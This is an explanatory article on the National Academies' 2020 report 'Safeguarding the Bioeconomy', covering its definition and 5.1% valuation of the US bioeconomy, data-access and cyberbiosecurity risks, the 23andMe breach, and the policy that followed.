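# The National Academies' 2020 report "Safeguarding the Bioeconomy": data, computing and biosecurity

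## What is the report, and how did it define and value the bioeconomy?

The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, private institutions that advise the country on scientific questions, published *Safeguarding the Bioeconomy* in January 2020. The report covers the part of the US economy based on biological research: engineered crops, medicines, enzymes, plant-based fuels, and the data, instruments and software used to develop and produce them. It proposed a definition of the bioeconomy, estimated its size for 2016, and treated biological data and laboratory software as things the country should both develop and protect. Its best-known figure, which is easy to misread, is that the bioeconomy accounts for about 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP).

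### The commission and the committee

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, requested and paid for the study. It had commercial and security concerns about rising foreign investment in biotechnology, theft of company secrets, and countries that limited American researchers' access to their data. The National Academies had already held three workshops on the bioeconomy, emerging technologies and the security of life-science data in 2014, 2015 and 2016, the first two for the FBI's Weapons of Mass Destruction Directorate.

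The 2020 report is a consensus study, which carries more weight than the published proceedings of a workshop, because proceedings present only the participants' opinions. For a consensus study, a committee of experts has to agree on the findings, outside reviewers criticize the draft in confidence, and the result stands as the Academies' position. The reviewers do not endorse the conclusions or see the final text.

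The committee had 17 members and began work in December 2018 under Thomas Connelly of the American Chemical Society. Its members included Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University; two staff of the National Defense University; and Patrick Boyle of Ginkgo Bioworks, a company that engineers microbes for other firms. Another member, Carol Corrado, an economist at The Conference Board, had helped develop the standard way of measuring investment in intangible assets such as research and software, and the report's valuation relies on that method. The committee met four times in the first half of 2019 and heard 36 speakers.

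The committee's statement of task required it to set out the scope of the bioeconomy, work out how to assess its value, and say how to recognize national leadership in it. The committee also had to identify economic and security risks and the gaps in policy around them, consider cybersecurity measures, and propose a way of tracking new developments. It was not asked to calculate the bioeconomy's value, but did so as a "pilot experiment" because it had gathered enough data.

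### The definition

Governments define "bioeconomy" differently. Most European governments count everything people grow or make from living material, including all farming, forestry and food processing. American definitions have tended to focus on biotechnology. The National Academies thought a very broad definition would include so many mature industries, such as wooden furniture, that it might show the bioeconomy shrinking while its newest parts boomed. They also thought a very narrow definition would make it difficult to compare the bioeconomy with those of other countries.

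Recommendation 1 asked the US government to adopt a single definition of the bioeconomy. The committee's definition has two clauses: the economic activity must grow out of new work in biotechnology and the life sciences, and it must be "enabled by technological advances in engineering and in computing and information sciences". The White House chose different wording in 2022.

The second clause is the main new part. The White House's 2012 *National Bioeconomy Blueprint* described an economy that uses research in the biological sciences to create economic activity and public benefit. The 2020 definition omits public benefit and adds two enabling fields, engineering and computing. Engineering provides the robots and miniature fluid systems that let a laboratory run thousands of experiments. Computing provides tools such as machine learning, which is software that learns patterns from examples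 instead of following rules a person wrote, and can help researchers skip experiments that are unlikely to work. Synthetic biology, the design or redesign of organisms to perform a chosen function, draws on both fields.

Naming computing in the definition affects what counts as part of the bioeconomy. SnapGene, a program for viewing and analyzing genetic sequences, counts, but a word processor in the same laboratory does not. Genome databases and pipetting robots also count. A crop qualifies if its breeders used large databases and computation, even if nobody engineered its genes, or if its grower uses AI to scout for weeds.

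The boundary is less consistent for chemicals and drugs, because the report classifies chemicals by how they are made and drugs by the research behind them. An industrial chemical such as 1,3-propanediol, used in carpet fibers, counts when modified bacteria make it but not when a chemical plant synthesizes it. Every pharmaceutical counts, however it is made, because biological research went into its discovery. This choice of criteria greatly affects the total.

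To get from a definition to numbers, the committee had to settle for activities on which someone collects data. The National Academies named six segments as an approximation:

- genetically modified crops and products;
- biobased industrial materials, including chemicals, plastics and fuels;
- biopharmaceuticals, biologics and other pharmaceuticals;
- consumer biotechnology, such as genetic testing;
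- research services for biotechnology firms, including test kits and sequencing;
- the design of data-driven treatments, but not patient care itself.

### The valuation for 2016

The report measures the bioeconomy by value added, which is the value of what a business sells minus the cost of what it bought from other businesses to make it. Value added summed over all industries equals GDP. Adding up sales instead would count the same corn twice, once when the farmer sells it and again in the price of the ethanol.

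There is no official data series on the bioeconomy's value added, so the committee pieced together its own estimate. For most biobased chemicals, plastics and enzymes, it used a 2018 study by Daystar and colleagues for the US Department of Agriculture. For crops and petrochemicals, it drew on Robert Carlson's estimates of revenues from genetic engineering. For medical instruments, it multiplied the industry's output by the industry's usual ratio of value added to output. Where it had no direct data, it assumed a share, such as counting biopharmaceuticals as 25% of all pharmaceuticals. Finally, it added investment in software and data, and research by governments, universities and nonprofits.

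Grouped, the National Academies figures look like this:

| Activity (2016, billions of dollars) | Current | Potential |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmaceuticals other than biopharmaceuticals | 93.4 | 24.9 |
| Biopharmaceuticals and biologics | 48.0 | 116.5 |
| Medical instruments | 77.8 | 77.8 |
| Research services | 43.1 | 43.1 |
| Crops | 36.7 | 46.1 |
| Biobased fuels, food ingredients, enzymes, chemicals and plastics | 39.1 | 196.5 |
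| Purchased software and data services | 5.6 | 7.9 |
| Public and nonprofit research, software and data | 58.7 | 58.7 |
| Total direct value added | 402.5 | 571.6 |

The current total, $402.5 billion, was 2.2% of that year's GDP of $18,715 billion. Drugs other than biopharmaceuticals are the largest item. Excluding them, as a stricter definition of "biotechnology" might, would lower the total to about $309 billion, or 1.7% of GDP. Biobased materials, the usual example of the bioeconomy, make up less than a tenth of the full total. The total includes no figure for consumer biotechnology because no study had estimated its revenue.

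The "potential" column shows a hypothetical case in which biological production methods already available in 2016 had completely displaced the non-biological ones. Most of the $169 billion difference comes from plastics (which would go from $1 billion to $68 billion), miscellaneous chemicals, and biorefined food ingredients. The calculation does not account for whether the switch would be profitable, so it is not a forecast.

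From here the committee moved to a different kind of quantity. An enzyme maker buys electricity and freight, and the value added by those suppliers is an indirect effect. Workers at the enzyme maker and at its suppliers spend their wages on rent and groceries, which is an induced effect. Economists estimate both from tables of what each industry buys from every other, and express the result as a multiplier on the direct figure. The committee used 2.5 for private industry and 1.7 for the public and nonprofit part:

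- private: $343.7 billion × 2.5 = $859.3 billion;
- public and nonprofit: $58.7 billion × 1.7 = $99.9 billion;
- together: $959.2 billion, or 5.1% of GDP.

The overall multiplier is about 2.4 (959.2 ÷ 402.5), so 58% of the $959.2 billion total is activity outside the bioeconomy as the committee defined it. Applying the same multipliers to the potential column gives $1,381.9 billion, or 7.4% of GDP.

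The committee chose its multiplier of 2.5 by judgment rather than deriving it. Daystar and colleagues had found 2.92 for biobased products, but the committee went lower because drugs, equipment and research services dominate its own total. It cited a figure of 2.41 for manufacturing as a whole, from a 2010 study by Popkin and Kobe. By the committee's own description, however, that study's multipliers cover only supply chains and leave out the spending of wages, which the 2.5 is supposed to include. Using 2.92 would have raised the headline figure from 5.1% to 5.9%. The chapter calls the result a "rough estimate", to be taken "only as suggestive". The report's summary gives 5.1% and $959.2 billion with a warning about gaps in the data, but it does not mention the multipliers or the direct figure.

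### Whether 5.1% is a share of GDP

The report's estimate of the bioeconomy is not a share of GDP in the ordinary sense, because it includes indirect and induced effects. Industries' shares of GDP add up to 100% because each dollar of value added belongs to one industry. With indirect and induced effects included, some dollars are counted more than once. The electricity an enzyme maker uses, for example, is counted in the utilities' share of GDP and again in the bioeconomy's total. If a multiplier of 2.4 were applied to every industry, the total would be 240% of GDP. The estimate also double counts within the bioeconomy, because crops that go to ethanol plants are counted directly as crops and again as supplies to ethanol, and a flat multiplier does not remove the overlap.

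The 2.2% figure is the better one to compare with another sector's share of GDP, though it is slightly too high because it includes some intangible investment that official GDP leaves out. Government economists also use it for this purpose. In 2022 an executive order told the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the agency that compiles US GDP, to study whether it could measure the bioeconomy, and the bureau published its answer in March 2023 (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2023). That study, *Developing a National Measure of the Economic Contributions of the Bioeconomy* (Highfill and Chambers, 2023), gives the committee's valuation as $402.5 billion, or 2.2%, because the bureau's accounts of special topics include only direct production. Measured that way, the digital economy was 10.2% of GDP in 2021.

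The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) has repeated the figure of roughly 5% of GDP without making that distinction. NIST, the federal standards institute, has cautioned that bioeconomy estimates can greatly exceed the corresponding value added.

Scope and multipliers can greatly change an estimate, as NIST's figures for biomanufacturing show. NIST includes many foods that the committee's definition tends to exclude. According to the summary on EuropaBio's *The US Biomanufacturing Economy* (2023), NIST put biomanufacturing at $438.8 billion directly and $1,363.8 billion with supply chains and other indirect value added. The narrower category of "advanced" biomanufacturing came to $94.6 billion directly.

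The Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO), the industry's US trade body, has publicized a much smaller estimate, which covers only the "industrial" part of what the committee measured. Bio.News' *U.S. industrial bioeconomy generates $210B and 643,992 jobs* reports that this part contributed $210.4 billion to GDP in 2023. The committee's nearest equivalent, the row for biobased fuels, food ingredients, enzymes, chemicals and plastics, was $39.1 billion directly, or about $98 billion after its multiplier. BIO's figure is about twice the latter. Seven years of growth and inflation explain some of the difference, and the two estimates may well define the industrial bioeconomy differently. The multiplier could also matter, because BIO's job total includes about 11 supported jobs for each direct job, and the dollar figure probably rests on a similar calculation.

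### Better statistics, and databases as assets

Much of this disagreement comes from statistics that sort businesses by industry. The official codes do not separate a plastic made by microbes from one made from oil. Federal research figures count bioengineering as engineering rather than life science. And if drivers replace gasoline with biofuel of the same value, GDP does not change, whatever the benefit to the climate.

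In Recommendation 2, the committee proposed ways to measure the bioeconomy better. It wanted the Commerce Department to collect more data and the government to revise the industry and product codes. It wanted the National Science Board, which oversees the National Science Foundation, to have the foundation track innovation in the bioeconomy. It also wanted the Bureau of Economic Analysis to lead work on a satellite account, a set of official statistics, tied to the national accounts, for an activity spread over many industries.

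The bureau's answer on the last point was discouraging for anyone who shares the committee's view of the bioeconomy. Highfill and Chambers found that a broad account covering all of agriculture and forestry was feasible, at a typical initial cost of about $2 million a year. They judged an account of biotechnology alone likely infeasible, because the data do not exist and a definition based on "innovation" has no rule for when a technique stops being innovative and becomes standard practice. They did report some progress on codes. The 2022 product classification added entries for biobased plastics, though the resulting data will not be available until the late 2020s.

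The committee also wanted the satellite account to list biological databases as assets, as national accounts already do with software and research. Its main example was GenBank, the public archive of genetic sequences. The federal center that runs GenBank cost about $134 million in 2019, and companies and laboratories everywhere use its data. Official figures include the spending but don't value the data separately. A government that doesn't know the value of a database will probably spend too little on maintaining and protecting it, and the National Academies thought current spending was very small compared with the likely benefits.

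Valuing a database is harder than listing it. Statisticians usually value an intangible asset at what it would cost to replace, with a running total:

stock this year = (1 − δ) × stock last year + new investment

Here δ is the fraction of value the asset loses each year. The bureau uses 10% for pharmaceutical research and 22% to 40% for research in the computer and software industries. With steady real investment of $100 million a year, the stock settles at $1 billion if δ is 10% and at $250 million if it is 40%. Nobody has measured δ for genetic data, which may even gain value as researchers combine old sequences with new kinds of records. The committee suggested estimating δ from how people use the archives over time. It also had only one year of investment figures for the private bioeconomy, so it published no asset value.

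Private databases are even harder to measure. The committee assumed that official software figures already include the databases firms build for themselves, but Highfill and Chambers say the international accounting rules then in force left them out. They expected the 2025 revision to include them. Early research at the bureau estimated US investment in all data at about $186 billion in 2021, without separating out biological data. Hospitals and other private health care organizations are probably among the largest holders of biological data. They spent $15.2 billion on data services and software in 2016, nearly three times as much as the firms the committee counted in the bioeconomy, but the committee left that spending out of its total.

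## Why did it treat biological data, automation and software as security concerns?

The committee wanted the government to count biological databases as assets, and it saw them as targets because they are valuable. Companies need biological data to develop drugs, crops and enzymes, so a competitor that obtains more of it gains an advantage. Automation and software were also a concern because a fault in a program that runs laboratory equipment can have physical effects.

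### The classes of risk

The National Academies sorted the risks into three classes:

- harm to the bioeconomy's growth, for example from weak research funding or a shortage of skilled workers;
- theft or corruption of valuable information, or unequal access to it;
- misuse of the bioeconomy's products or facilities, including the use of biology to cause disease.

In 2012 the Supreme Court narrowed what counts as a patentable discovery in medicine. Chao and Mapes (2016), whom the National Academies cited, found that the share of personalized-medicine patent applications rejected as ineligible then rose from 15.9% to 86.4%. The committee relied on court cases for evidence of theft. Prosecutors accused four former employees of the drug company Genentech of taking trade secrets to help a Taiwanese firm, and a rice breeder in Kansas stole seeds engineered to produce human proteins.

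The committee warned that measures against theft might damage the bioeconomy more than the theft itself. Screening out foreign researchers, for example, might stop some thefts, but foreign-born scientists made up 46.9% of the PhD-level workforce in the biological, agricultural and environmental sciences in 2015.

The committee did not rank the risks. The National Academies noted that the committee used only public information, so the intelligence office that sponsored the study may well have evidence that the committee never saw. The committee mostly did not separate economic risks from national security risks, because the same biotechnology has commercial and military uses. It also did not estimate what losing leadership in the field would cost, as the National Academies acknowledged. Its analysis can therefore show that a harm is possible, and sometimes that it has happened, but not which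 harm a government should spend money on first.

### Unequal access to data

The National Academies said questions about openness and reciprocity were the "central impetus" for the study. The committee was concerned about asymmetric access, in which one country can use another's biological data but does not share its own. It argued that the United States publishes its data while some other countries keep theirs closed, and that foreign laboratories can collect more American data by selling cheap DNA sequencing. Foreign companies would then have larger combined datasets and could find and patent treatments earlier. If American drugmakers lost enough business, the United States would depend on foreign suppliers, who could overcharge it or put political pressure on it.

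There is good evidence that the United States shares much of its biological data openly. GenBank alone gives anyone free access to hundreds of millions of DNA sequences. But not all human data is open. Researchers need authorization to use federal medical records, which often have details removed. Private companies such as 23andMe, which sells genetic tests to consumers, hold some of the largest collections.

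The evidence that other countries close off their biological samples and data is mixed. Russia banned the export of all human biological samples in 2007 and later loosened the ban to a restriction. China lets foreign scientists study its citizens' genetic material only with a Chinese partner and prior official approval. The European Union and Brazil, which the committee also discussed, set conditions for protecting data rather than forbidding its export.

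Britain is a counterexample because UK Biobank, a health study of 500,000 volunteers, has accepted applications from researchers anywhere in the world, including those at companies, since 2012. The National Academies reported that a Boston group used it to develop a genetic score for heart disease risk, and many of the group's members founded a company with $191 million in backing. The committee also acknowledged that some countries share more data than the United States does.

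The committee used BGI, a Chinese company, as its example of the security concern raised by cheap sequencing. BGI's low prices let it compete for work from American health care providers. If BGI or a similar firm kept the sequences, it would build up a collection of American data, and no American firm could build a similar collection of Chinese data. The report presented this as a possibility and gave no evidence that BGI had kept any sequences.

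The claim that larger datasets help is well supported. Many diseases involve a large number of genes, each with a small effect, and researchers find those genes by comparing the genomes of people with and without the disease. Detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many people. Companies have paid large sums for such data. Amgen bought deCODE, an Icelandic genetics company, for $415 million in 2012, and Regeneron has spent an estimated hundreds of millions of dollars on its agreement with Geisinger, a Pennsylvania health system.

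The committee added a qualification from a 2019 report by the consultancies Gryphon Scientific and Rhodium Group, that American data may be more valuable per patient for developing drugs to sell worldwide because the US population is so diverse. American firms would then lose less by missing foreign data, while foreign firms would gain more from American data.

The committee's argument that better access to data leads to patents is weaker. Its main example was the gene PCSK9. People with certain mutations in it have low cholesterol and less heart disease, and Amgen designed an antibody that imitates the effect. Regulators approved the antibody in 2015, and a judge then barred a rival product from Sanofi. That injunction did not last, and in 2023 the Supreme Court held the Amgen patents at issue invalid. The discovery also depended more on finding people with the right mutations than on having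 the most data. The committee offered no case in which a foreign company developed a treatment before an American company did because it had better access to data.

Dependence on foreign suppliers is the most speculative step, since it requires American firms to keep losing to foreign competitors and then go out of business. The committee's closest thing to evidence is the 2008 contamination of heparin, a blood thinner. Investigators linked 81 deaths to supplies from 12 Chinese companies. The case shows the danger of badly supervised suppliers, but it involved neither coercion nor genetic data.

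Foreign progress can also benefit American patients, who get a treatment sooner if a foreign company develops it first and US regulators approve it. American producers bear the losses until the country becomes dependent on foreign suppliers. The committee concluded that the effect of data policies on a country's position needed "further scrutiny", which seems right given how little evidence there is for the later steps.

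Data access could also become harder for everyone. Members of the UN Convention on Biological Diversity were discussing whether countries should share in the profits from digital gene sequences of organisms found on their territory. Hiemstra, Brink and van Hintum (2019) warned that tracing the origin of these sequences would be unworkable for products such as food enzymes. Dutch users of genetic resources told them that negotiators overestimated the value of any single sequence.

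### Personal genomes

Unlike most stolen data, genetic data cannot be replaced. A bank can issue a new card number, but a person's genome lasts for life and also contains information about relatives. For the same reason, removing names does not reliably make genetic data anonymous.

A person who has never taken a genetic test can be identified through relatives who have. In 2018, police used this method to identify the Golden State Killer, a murderer active in the 1970s and 1980s. They compared crime-scene DNA with profiles on a public genealogy site and found distant relatives. They then used family trees to narrow down the suspects and confirmed the match with a direct DNA test. Erlich and colleagues (2018) estimated that this kind of search would find a third cousin or closer for about 60% of Americans of European descent.

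The National Academies also treated genetic data as a national security concern. Their report warned that a foreign intelligence agency could search an official's or soldier's genome for a disease risk or behavioral tendency and use it for extortion or manipulation. The committee conceded that nobody may ever be able to link a genetic trait to a particular decision, though it expected the science of genes and behavior to improve. It gave no example of anyone using genetic data this way.

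The abuses the report could document did not depend on stealing data or sending it abroad, so better protection against foreign access would not have helped. Chinese authorities collected DNA under the guise of health checks and used it to identify Uighurs, a mostly Muslim ethnic group. A school in Palo Alto dismissed a boy who had genetic markers for cystic fibrosis but not the disease.

The committee was more doubtful about weapons aimed at genetic groups. Such a weapon would need a genetic marker that the intended victims share and other people lack, and an agent that causes disease only where the marker is present. Markers are often just more common in one group than in another, so a weapon would probably miss some of its targets and harm other people. Genetic groups also may not match the national, political or religious groups an attacker might want to target. The committee saw further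 technical obstacles to making the agent, but recommended continued monitoring because the science was moving quickly.

### Software, instruments and databases

By 2020 researchers had begun to use "cyberbiosecurity" for the study of security weaknesses where the life sciences, information systems, biosecurity and cybersecurity meet. The National Academies accepted that most of the bioeconomy's computer risks are the same as any other sector's. The bioeconomy differs in the sensitivity of its data and the possibility that an intrusion could have a biological result.

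Part of the reason is a future capability the committee called abstraction. A designer would type in the traits wanted in a protein, microbe or plant cell, and software would return a design, without the designer needing to know which genetic sequences produce those traits. This would take more computing power for more complex organisms. The committee did not spell out the security problem, but one follows fairly directly. A designer who never looks at the sequence has to trust the software, and may not notice if someone has tampered with it.

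Automation removes another human check, because machines now do much of the handling that people used to do. Researchers often store and share the results through cloud services, which the committee was undecided about. Specialists usually run these services more securely than a small laboratory could, but customers can still expose their own data by setting access controls badly.

Some of this software is part of a cyber-physical system, meaning it controls physical equipment, such as a DNA synthesizer or the building services of a containment laboratory. An intrusion could lead to faulty or dangerous material, or interfere with containment. The risk is worse because laboratories often keep expensive instruments for years after the maker of the operating system has stopped fixing security flaws. In commercial settings, regulation is often a bigger obstacle to updates than cost. In a survey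 by Millett and colleagues (2019), over 90% of biotechnology and cybersecurity leaders said that people were devoting too little time and money to these risks. The survey did not measure how often attacks happen.

Open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, poses a different kind of risk. Much of the bioeconomy's software began as university research projects. It often has no clear record of who changed the code or why, and no system for finding and fixing errors. Someone could add a harmful change and wait for companies to adopt it. Programs that share a component can also share its flaws, which persist in products whose makers fail to update it. The committee did not think open code was inherently less secure, and pointed to the Firefox browser as a well-managed example. Proprietary software is also at risk from corrupt or coerced employees.

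Tampering with data could be harder to notice than theft, because the data is still there. Altered health records could lead doctors to give the wrong treatment, and altered production data could spoil a product. A digital signature lets users check that a file has not changed since someone signed it, but it would help only if they knew that the right person had signed. It also would not correct honest mistakes, and the National Academies noted that public databases already contain duplicate, inaccurate and contradictory entries.

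The committee's best-documented case of harm to a database resulted from a loss of funding, not an attack. The Arabidopsis Information Resource, a database on a plant that geneticists use as a model, had 61,000 users worldwide in 2014. The National Academies reported that after its main national funding ended, its operators cut back their work and began charging for subscriptions.

### The record of incidents

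To show that these threats were real, the National Academies printed a timeline of 43 cybersecurity events from February 2015 to July 2019. It came from an early draft of a study at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, and one of the study's authors, Katherine Charlet, sat on the committee. Most of the entries have little to do with biotechnology:

| Type of event | Entries |
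|---|---|
| Breaches and ransomware at hospitals, insurers and other health care organizations | 26 |
| Intrusions at drug, biotechnology, research and agricultural companies | 5 |
| Security flaws in medical devices and dispensing systems | 4 |
| Weaknesses in, or attacks on, genetic software and DNA technology | 4 |
| A ransomware attack on the city of Atlanta and related criminal charges | 3 |
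| An attack on a water treatment plant | 1 |

The committee took the timeline as evidence that bioeconomy companies are "major targets" for attackers with financial or national motives, but the timeline is weak support for that claim. The committee's definition of the bioeconomy leaves out patient care, so most of the 26 health care incidents fall outside it. Hospitals hold a lot of biological data, but it is unclear from the entries whether anyone took genetic data. Because the timeline includes only selected incidents, it also cannot show whether biotechnology firms suffer more attacks than other firms.

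Of the four entries closest to the committee's special concerns, three describe weaknesses that researchers found or demonstrated. The fourth is a news report that Iranian hackers were targeting software used with DNA sequencers. None of the 43 entries describes a dangerous biological result.

The most telling case may be the drugmaker Merck. In 2017, NotPetya, malware aimed at Ukraine, spread to Merck and disrupted production, including of a vaccine. The attackers had no particular interest in biology. The case fits the committee's view that standard defenses would stop most attacks, and it suggests that ordinary malware was a more pressing danger than attacks aimed at biology.

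### The role of machine learning

The National Academies committee treated machine learning mainly as a reason why data is valuable. It thought that applying AI to biological datasets held particular promise for the bioeconomy, and that other countries could disrupt American leadership in this area. It also described how companies use machine learning to identify patients with a given condition from electronic health records.

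In the chapter on risks, the National Academies described machine learning as a way researchers use sensitive datasets, for example to relate a protein's sequence to its three-dimensional shape, predict how patients will respond to a treatment, or identify new drugs. The danger in these passages is that someone will steal or misuse the data.

The report also presents machine learning as a possible protection. Privacy-preserving methods can remove identifying details from a database while leaving it useful for research, and might ease some countries' objections to sharing data. But this can also remove information that researchers need. Fredrikson and colleagues (2014) studied this problem for warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose depends partly on a patient's genes.

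The chapter does not treat a trained model as a hazard in itself, nor does it discuss people stealing a model, corrupting one through its training data, or using one to design something harmful. The discussion of abstraction comes closest, but the committee attributed that capability to computational tools in general.

### The 23andMe breach and bankruptcy

The committee mentioned 23andMe several times, both as an owner of valuable data and for its unusually explicit privacy policies. In October 2023 the company disclosed that attackers had logged in to customers' accounts with passwords reused from other websites. By its count, they got into about 14,000 accounts, or 0.1% of the total. From there they obtained information about roughly 6.9 million people, because many customers had chosen to share their profiles with genetic relatives.

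The 23andMe breach supports two of the committee's points. The committee had listed multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, among the basic protections against stolen logins. 23andMe offered this but did not require it until after the breach. The committee had also warned that one person's genetic data exposes relatives, although in this case a sharing feature exposed them rather than analysis of DNA. For most of the victims, the attackers got names, ancestry estimates and family connections, not raw genetic data. They advertised lists of customers with Ashkenazi Jewish and Chinese ancestry, so genetic data did help someone single out ethnic groups, though no biological weapon was involved. In June 2025 Britain's data regulator fined the company £2.31 million for failing to protect its users.

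By then 23andMe had filed for bankruptcy, in March 2025, with about 15 million customers' data among its main assets. The committee had considered the purchase of an American data holder by a foreign company, but not the failure of a data holder. Regeneron, the drugmaker that had paid for access to Geisinger's patients, offered $256 million. TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, then bid $305 million and completed the purchase in July 2025, so the database remained under American ownership.

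The price came to about $20 per customer, while Amgen had paid the equivalent of thousands of dollars for each person in deCODE's collection. The comparison is rough because both buyers acquired a whole business, but it fits the committee's observation that genetic data is most valuable when it comes with detailed medical information.

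## What did it recommend, and what was done?

Besides its advice on defining and measuring the bioeconomy, the committee made seven recommendations, numbered 3 to 9. Five are for the federal government alone. The other two, on cybersecurity, are wholly or partly for companies and laboratories. Later policy resembles this advice in many places, but few of the policy documents credit the report. The policy closest to the advice, a 2022 executive order, was in force for two and a half years.

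### A White House coordinating body

In Recommendation 3, the committee asked for a White House body to coordinate bioeconomy policy because many agencies fund or regulate biology, but none is responsible for monitoring the whole bioeconomy. A senior White House official would chair the body, and its members would come from science, economic, regulatory and security agencies. The committee did not specify its form. It could be a working group under an existing White House office, or Congress could create it, as it did the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates the research of 20 departments and agencies.

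The new body would write a national strategy and keep it up to date. To inform the strategy, each science agency would report every two years on its horizon scanning, a regular search for early signs of new technologies and threats. The committee also wanted the government to use its buying power, and suggested purchasing targets and a public dashboard. Federal agencies already had to prefer biobased products that cost no more and worked as well as the alternatives, but no regular report showed how much they bought.

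Much of this appeared in *Executive Order 14081*, which President Biden signed in September 2022. It put the national security adviser in charge of coordination, in consultation with the president's economic and science advisers. It required yearly reports and agency scorecards on biobased purchases, as well as horizon scanning for new products and foreign threats. The order relied on the National Security Council's existing process instead of creating a new body, though the White House added a National Bioeconomy Board in March 2024.

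Executive Order 14081 does not mention the 2020 report. It defines the bioeconomy differently, as "economic activity derived from the life sciences", and omits the committee's proposed clause on engineering and computing. The Congressional Research Service's *White House Initiative to Advance the Bioeconomy, E.O. 14081* (2022) discusses the committee's call for a strategy just before it describes the order, but does not say that one led to the other. The committee had heard in May 2019 that White House staff were planning some kind of coordination, and the White House held a bioeconomy summit that October, before the report came out. The report may well have strengthened the case for the order, but the White House could have issued a similar one without it.

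President Trump revoked the order on March 14, 2025, through *Executive Order 14236* (White House, 2025), which gives only a general reason for cancelling a long list of Biden-era actions. *President Trump Revokes 2022 EO on Advancing Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2025) quotes the accompanying fact sheet's criticism that the order "funneled Federal resources into radical biotech and biomanufacturing initiatives" in the name of environmental policy. The quoted criticism was about spending, not coordination or security. Agencies had already done some of the work the order called for, including a report on biomanufacturing capacity that the White House (2024) released in November 2024, but they no longer had to follow it up.

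The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 directs the president to run a national initiative on engineering biology, partly to improve how agencies plan research together. This piece of coordination survived because it is in a statute, which an executive order cannot repeal. It is mainly about research, so it is narrower than what the committee wanted.

In April 2025, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, a bipartisan body that Congress created in 2021, again proposed a permanent office. Its final report made 49 recommendations, including a coordinating office in the White House. The Council on Competitiveness' *The U.S. Bioeconomy Policy Landscape* (2026) reports that 17 provisions in line with the Commission's priorities became law, in whole or part, through the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026. None of them created the office. The Council's summary describes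 the office as established, but its entry on the National Biotechnology Initiative Act, which would create the office, shows that Congress was still considering the bill in April 2026, after a Senate hearing in March.

### Research money and foreign scientists

In Recommendation 4, the committee said the government should prioritize basic research in biology, engineering and computing, and training at every level, including through community colleges. The committee thought federal investment had stagnated while other countries were spending more. It said keeping the U.S. lead would probably require a return to the investment levels of the 1990s and early 2000s, but it did not name a sum.

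The White House said the 2022 order came with more than $2 billion. The largest item the Congressional Research Service lists is $1 billion over five years from the Defense Department to build up domestic biomanufacturing. That money goes more to industrial capacity than to the basic research the committee had in mind. In 2025 the Commission asked for at least $15 billion over five years for biotechnology, so its members evidently thought funding was still inadequate.

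Recommendation 4-1, that the country should keep attracting scientists from abroad, was more contested. Security officials had been arguing since 2018 that some of those scientists were a threat. Edward Priestap, an assistant director of the FBI, told a Senate subcommittee that universities were "valuable, vulnerable, and viable targets for foreign espionage". He said that some visitors stole unpublished data, grant proposals, samples and software. A foreign intelligence service could also wait until a researcher came home and then ask what they had learned, without having given them any instructions beforehand.

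Officials were especially worried about talent recruitment programs such as China's Thousand Talents, which offered overseas experts salaries, laboratories and titles to bring their knowledge to China. Some awards required researchers to leave in China any intellectual property they developed there, and not to report it to their American institutions.

In August 2018, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, wrote to more than 10,000 institutions with concerns about diverted intellectual property, leaks of confidential grant proposals and undisclosed foreign funding. By June 2019 it had notified 61 institutions of apparent violations and referred 16 cases to its parent department's inspector general. In response, MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston moved to dismiss three researchers and Emory University fired two, while Baylor College of Medicine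 kept four faculty members and helped them complete their disclosures.

The committee agreed with part of this. It treated hiding foreign funding from a grant agency, or leaking a proposal received for confidential review, as misconduct regardless of who does it. Secret funding can lead two governments to pay for the same work, and a leaked proposal gives a competitor the applicant's ideas.

The committee thought some of what officials called academic espionage was a normal result of people studying abroad. Most academic research is meant for publication, in enough detail for others to repeat it. Researchers who leave a laboratory take their expertise to the next one, and the committee called the idea that foreign researchers would leave with no knowledge "not well reasoned". Foreign researchers also contribute ideas to the American projects they work on.

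The report favored action against individuals over restrictions based on nationality, which would also fall on people who had done nothing wrong and might persuade good scientists to go elsewhere. A university or the government can refuse an appointment or a visa to someone it reasonably suspects, or remove them from a laboratory. Charles Vest, a former president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had made the argument with his "leaky bucket theorem," which held that it matters more to keep filling the bucket than to plug every leak.

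The disagreement over blanket measures depends a lot on whether officials can tell who is stealing, because measures aimed at individuals are enough if they can. The committee admitted that the problem is much harder when a government seems to encourage theft among its nationals but nobody knows which of them are involved. It also said it could not evaluate all the risks, because many details of the cases were not public. It did not estimate how much research was leaking or how many scientists restrictions would drive away, so its case against blanket measures is plausible but rests on judgment.

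The report proposed letting a group of leading scientists see the secret evidence and advise on policy before agencies imposed it. At the time, agencies disagreed about foreign talent programs. The Department of Energy barred its staff, contractors and grant recipients from the programs of countries it considered risky, while Michael Lauer, NIH's head of outside research, said China's Thousand Talents program was not itself a threat and that the problem was failure to disclose.

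In February 2022 the Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a program of prosecutions for economic espionage and research fraud, after complaints that it treated scientists of Chinese origin as suspects. Later that year, however, the CHIPS and Science Act barred people in "malign" foreign talent programs from federal research awards, a rule closer to the Energy Department's position.

### Supply chains and foreign investment

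In Recommendation 5, the committee asked the government to bring together science and economic officials with security clearances to advise the security agencies. These officials would identify which parts of the bioeconomy's supply chains were critical to the country and help the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a cabinet-level body that reviews foreign purchases of American companies for security risks.

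The investment committee usually tries to negotiate conditions that reduce the risk, such as limits on access to data. If that fails, it can recommend that the president block the deal. In 2018, Congress extended the committee's powers to cover smaller investments that give a foreign investor access to a company's private technical information. The National Academies thought the committee's staff would need specialists to judge the value of such information in biotechnology.

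In the largest deal the committee described, the state-owned China National Chemical Corporation bought Syngenta, a seed and pesticide company, for $43 billion. The purchase included 33 research sites and more than 4,000 employees in the United States. US trade officials saw such purchases as part of a Chinese state program to acquire foreign technology.

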